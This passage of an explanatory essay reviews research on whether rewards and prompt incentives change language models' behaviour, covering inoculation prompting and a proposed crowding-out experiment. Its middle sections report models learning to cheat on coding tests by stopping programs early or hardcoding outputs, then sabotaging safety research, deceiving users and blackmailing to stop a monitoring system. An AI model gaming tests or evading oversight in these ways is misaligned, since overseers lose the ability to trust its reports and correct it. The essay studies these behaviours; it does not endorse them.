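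The training method could also hide an overshoot. Engineers often penalise a model for moving too far from a reference copy. This penalty would pull checking back towards 40% if the reference is the original model, but would help keep it at 50% if they replace the reference with the copy trained on step rewards. Both copies in the experiment should therefore have the same reference throughout.

The researchers would also have to separate the behaviour from the way the model writes it down. Raj and colleagues found that 95% of a 35-point rise in their model's maths score came from the model putting its final answer in the required box more often. A model that lost its step rewards might stop labelling its checks while still doing them, much as Scottish doctors may have continued some checks they no longer recorded.

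Researchers would also need to compare the two copies several times after the step rewards stop. In the playroom simulation, the agent that never had an external reward eventually became as inactive as the other one, so a single measurement at the end would have missed the earlier difference between them.

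## Does it matter what a model takes a reward to mean?

The agent in the playroom simulation became less active without drawing any conclusion from its reward. Several explanations of crowding out in people, however, depend on how they interpret the reward. Overjustification depends on what people infer about their own motives, signalling on what they infer about the task, and cognitive evaluation theory on whether they feel controlled. If language models also respond to the meaning of a reward, the same step reward could have different effects depending on how someone describes it.

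A model can read an incentive offered in its prompt, but a training reward may never be mentioned in any text. So far, offering incentives in prompts has done little to improve the quality of models' work. Changing the descriptions in training prompts, however, has sometimes changed what a model learned from being rewarded for the same act.

### Promising a model an outcome it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They first had seven models make thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving one person or saving 60 giant pandas. They used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings were consistent and correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices the researchers had set aside for checking.

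Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promise. The researchers used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt.

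| Version tested | Compared with | Comparisons won, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Highly ranked outcome | Healthcare at a children's hospital, for every model | 48.6% |
| Direct appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

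The first result is close to the 50% expected by chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 model-task combinations showed a reliable benefit from the preferred outcome, whereas the appeal for effort helped in 25 of them. Neither a wider gap between the two outcomes in a model's ranking nor letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made a reliable difference. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high and low outcomes ended in a tie.

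The appeal for effort shows that the models could produce better entries and that the judges could recognise them. It doesn't show that the models had been holding back for lack of motivation, because an appeal for effort is also an instruction about what to write. For example, the appeal made the incident reports 66 words longer on average and their recommendations more concrete.

The models did respond to some of the promised outcomes. For the last comparison, Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. Even after the researchers removed outright refusals, the remaining entries were worse than those written with no outcome at stake. So an offer may affect a model's work when earlier training has taught the model to respond to what is offered, even if the model's general ranking of outcomes has no such effect. The study did not include the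 most capable models available at the time.

### Offering money for right answers

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) found that money had no detectable effect. They gave 23 models eight short tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and copying distorted text. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each of five prompts. With a neutral prompt that did not mention money, the models got 68.5% of the answers right. The table gives the results for the other four prompts.

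| Prompt | Says there is no payment | Offers $0.50 per right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Tells the model it is a human participant | 68.6% | 68.6% |

A language model can write a longer or shorter chain of reasoning, and a single appeal improved the writing in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. Belotti and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they say that a model has no effort to adjust because its architecture fixes the computation and it is in effect always trying its hardest.

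A simpler explanation is that the tasks left little room for effort to help. The models averaged at least 90% on four of the eight tasks. On three others they averaged 37% or less, apparently because they were bad at counting, copying symbols exactly or solving a puzzle from an image. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that offering models money greatly raises or lowers their performance in general. Their scores showed no drop like the one Gneezy and Rustichini found among students offered very small payments.

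Incentives may also affect whether a model cheats. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on puzzle games with deliberate loopholes. Some prompts promised a reward for winning and punishment for losing, and others threatened to replace the model if it failed. This pressure affected cheating less than the researchers expected.

### Telling a model that effort is pointless

Discouragement has had clearer effects than reward. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) gave five models 1,305 small tasks, including writing code and counting to a billion. They asked each model to rate its motivation for each task out of 100. In separate sessions, they had it do the task or choose between two tasks. Some prompts began with a sentence meant to raise or lower motivation.

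The table shows how often the models chose a task when the researchers attached such a sentence to it and not to the alternative.

| Sentence attached to the task | Average | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 48.1–51.1% |
| Success will earn $1,000 | 81.1% | 67.9–95.1% |
| A threat of punishment | 62.1% | 43.2–78.6% |
| The task is probably too hard and effort is futile | 12.5% | 0.7–24.7% |

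When the models had to do a task, telling them it was meaningless or futile made their work shorter and worse, and lowered a judging model's rating of the effort in it. Sentences meant to motivate the models raised their ratings of their own motivation but did not consistently improve their work. In four of the five models, a threat to take money away had a larger effect than a promise of money, which resembles people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

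The message about futility ended with the words "there is no point in trying hard". Like an appeal for effort, this is close to an instruction about how much work to do. A model that had learned only to follow instructions might respond with shorter and worse work.

These results don't show an undermining effect, because Nahum and colleagues did not measure what the models did after an offer had ended. They did ask the model after some tasks how motivated it would be to do a similar one, but only when the prompt had contained no incentive. The answers therefore can't show whether a promise of $1,000 left a model less interested in the next task.

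### Motives or patterns learned from human text?

Nahum and colleagues conclude that language models behave as if they have motivation. The models' ratings of how motivating each task was were stable when the researchers asked twice, and the ratings predicted which tasks the models chose in separate sessions. Models also tended to do better on tasks they rated as more motivating, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41.

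That last result may have another explanation. The tasks included 169 that required physical actions and 70 that a model ought to refuse. A model would probably rate these as unmotivating and also do them badly, even if motivation had no effect on its work.

The models' ratings also resemble what people write about motivation. Nahum and colleagues split 162 people into two groups, one judging how motivated a typical human would be to do various tasks and the other judging a typical AI system. Across 60 tasks, the judgements about humans correlated with the models' own ratings (0.47). For example, people expected humans, but not language models, to be keen to volunteer at an animal shelter, and the models rated themselves as highly motivated to do it. A model can't spend $1,000, but text by people contains many examples of someone choosing the job that pays. Nahum and colleagues suggest that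 models may learn patterns of human motivation from such text.

A pattern learned from text could still work as a motive if it guided a model's behaviour across many situations. People who want to save lives will say so in a questionnaire and also work harder when lives depend on it. Zhou and Ackerman looked for this kind of transfer and did not find it. In Nahum and colleagues' experiment, money strongly affected which task the models chose but did not reliably affect how well they did it. So far, at least in these models, the evidence fits a collection of learned responses to particular kinds of prompt better than it fits a general motive.

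Crowding out depends less on how a reward is labelled than on whether training is involved. An offer of a reward in a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so any effect ends with the conversation unless someone trains the model on what it wrote. A description that accompanies a reward in training could have a lasting effect.

### Cheating with and without permission

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat and then misbehaved in unrelated situations, for instance by sabotaging safety research, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the misbehaviour did not spread.

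Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main results with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that a correct program would fail. The model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code. It earned its reward for passing under each of these training prompts:

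- The ordinary prompt described the two cheats as weaknesses that some training tasks might have.
- One permissive prompt added that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script.
- Another asked the model to cheat whenever it could, because this would help developers find weaknesses, and called cheating "helpful, aligned behavior in this case".

Jose and Stastny then measured how often the trained models deceived users, helped with harmful requests, blackmailed someone to stop a monitoring system or framed a colleague. Models that had learned to cheat under the ordinary prompt misbehaved more than before, but those that had cheated with permission misbehaved about as often as models that had never learned to cheat.

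The increase under the ordinary prompt was modest. Without the blackmail test, the combined misbehaviour score rose only from 0.265 to 0.298. The result also depends on the model and the training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four other open models, which learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned only sometimes. The prompt that asked for cheating gave the highest average misbehaviour in their experiment, though the error bars were wide. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports nevertheless describe using the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

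### Why a description might change what a model learns

The technique is called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested it by training models to imitate written examples, without rewards. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With no special prompt, the model learned both habits. When they began every training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and then tested the model without it, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

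Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so that training has less reason to change the model as a whole. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model chooses between two responses and gives one of them with probability p. Each time training reinforces that response, the push towards it is proportional to

1 − p

If the model answers in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% with it, the push is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. Reinforcement learning also multiplies the push by the advantage. So training has to change a model much less if it already cheats because the prompt asks it to than if it has to learn to cheat against its usual tendencies.

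The meaning of the prompt seems to matter as well as its presence. Tan and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code, which can make them misbehave more widely. A prompt mentioning a habit of putting subtle errors in code prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, while a similarly worded prompt that did not mention errors had no such effect. In another experiment, they taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these invented facts worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them.

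Other experiments suggest that models also respond to superficial cues. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers tied misbehaviour to a made-up token. Prompts that negated the original instruction often still brought the misbehaviour back, which should not happen if the model responded only to the instruction's meaning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* mentions work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the benefit to having a fixed prompt during training, regardless of its content.

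Inoculation can also leave a behaviour tied to its prompt instead of removing it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated almost every time with the prompt used in training and hardly ever without it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were more likely to bring back a suppressed behaviour if they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training.

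### When stated beliefs and learning diverge

If a model's interpretation of cheating determines what it learns, changing its beliefs beforehand should work as well as changing the prompt. Jose and Stastny tried this by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in training tasks. Afterwards the model described cheating more favourably, held to this view when challenged and approved more of its own cheating.

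When the researchers then rewarded the model for cheating under the ordinary prompt, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Some of this difference existed before the reward training, because the documents had made the model more willing to use blackmail. But even with the blackmail test left out, the reward training raised its score more than it raised the others' scores.

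In other cases, invented documents can change what a model learns from later rewards. Jose and Stastny used about 19,000 documents to link cheating with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right. After reward training taught this model to cheat, it gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Learning to cheat had no such effect on the original model, which had not been given the documents. They think it is easier to create a new association than to override an existing one, such as the one between cheating and bad character. In any case, a model's stated opinion of a rewarded act does not reliably predict what the reward will teach it.

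### How far this resembles overjustification

A child who draws to win a certificate has a reason to draw other than liking it. Similarly, a prompt with instructions to cheat provides a reason for cheating other than a general tendency to cheat. In both cases, the context in which someone rewards an act affects what the child or the model does later in a different setting.

The same process can weaken the learning of harmless or useful habits. Tan and colleagues found that a model trained with a prompt asking for capitals almost never used them later, although every training example contained them. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that adding a few examples showing only the desired behaviour helped models retain it. If engineers stated in every training prompt that checking an answer earns points, the model might learn to check its answers mainly when a prompt mentions points.

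But Lepper's nursery children already liked drawing, and the promise of a certificate seems to have weakened that interest. The inoculation experiments mostly prevented a new tendency from forming, so their results are not evidence of crowding out, which means weakening a tendency that already exists.

The theories also explain the change differently. Overjustification requires the model to draw a conclusion about its motives, whereas in the calculation above, training changes the model less because the response was already likely, and no such conclusion is needed. The misbehaviour that returned under negated prompts fits a learned link between a cue and a behaviour better than it fits a conclusion about motives.

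Another difference is that the training prompts described the act, whereas Lepper's team varied whether children knew about the reward in advance. The permissive prompts did not state that cheating would earn a reward. Nobody seems to have tested whether announcing a reward for an existing habit in the training prompt makes a model lose that habit.

### What a direct test would need

Researchers would have to start with a model that already has the habit, such as one that checks its answers by a second method without any instruction or reward to do so. They would measure how often it checks, make four copies and continue training them all with an outcome reward. Three copies would also get a step reward for checking.

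The expected reward could be points for each check, announced in the training prompt. The unexpected reward would be the same points without the announcement. "Unannounced" is more accurate than "unexpected", because after thousands of rewarded checks a model may come to represent the reward even if no prompt mentions it. The table gives invented results that would support overjustification if every copy had spent 40% of its free time on checking before training.

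| Training prompt | Step reward for checking | Free time spent on checking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Announces points for checking | Yes | 25% |
| Doesn't mention points | Yes | 45% |
| Contains an irrelevant sentence of similar length | Yes | 45% |
| Doesn't mention points | No | 38% |

The irrelevant sentence is included because a model trained with any fixed prompt might learn to show a habit only when that prompt is present. If the copy with that sentence also fell to 25%, the announcement's meaning would not be the cause. If all three rewarded copies fell, the step reward would be harmful however the prompt described it.

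An announcement would probably make a model check more often and earn more points, giving it more practice than the others. To prevent this, the researchers could have one copy write all the attempts and train the three rewarded copies on the same attempts and rewards, changing only the prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed inoculation prompting independently, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, and proposed a similar swap of prompts for reinforcement learning.

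After the step reward and its announcement stopped, the researchers would test the copies before any further training. For the free-choice measure, each copy would have a fixed amount of text in which it could check a finished solution, start a new puzzle, write a story or stop. A model trained to be helpful may still do whatever the prompt seems to suggest, so the researchers should compare each copy with the original model on the same set of differently worded prompts.

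They should then bring back the announcement without the reward. If the first copy then checked as often as the others under the same prompt, it would have learned to check when a prompt mentions points, rather than lost the habit altogether. Asking the model whether it still likes checking would not answer this question, because stated opinions and later behaviour diverged so far in Jose and Stastny's experiment.

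A further version could test whether the meaning of the announcement causes the drop. The researchers would teach some copies, but not others, that an invented phrase such as "a teal session" means that checks earn points, and then put the phrase in every training prompt for both groups. If only the copies taught its meaning later checked less, the wording itself could not explain the drop. Tan and colleagues' experiment with Alice and Bob suggests that models can learn such associations well enough for this test.
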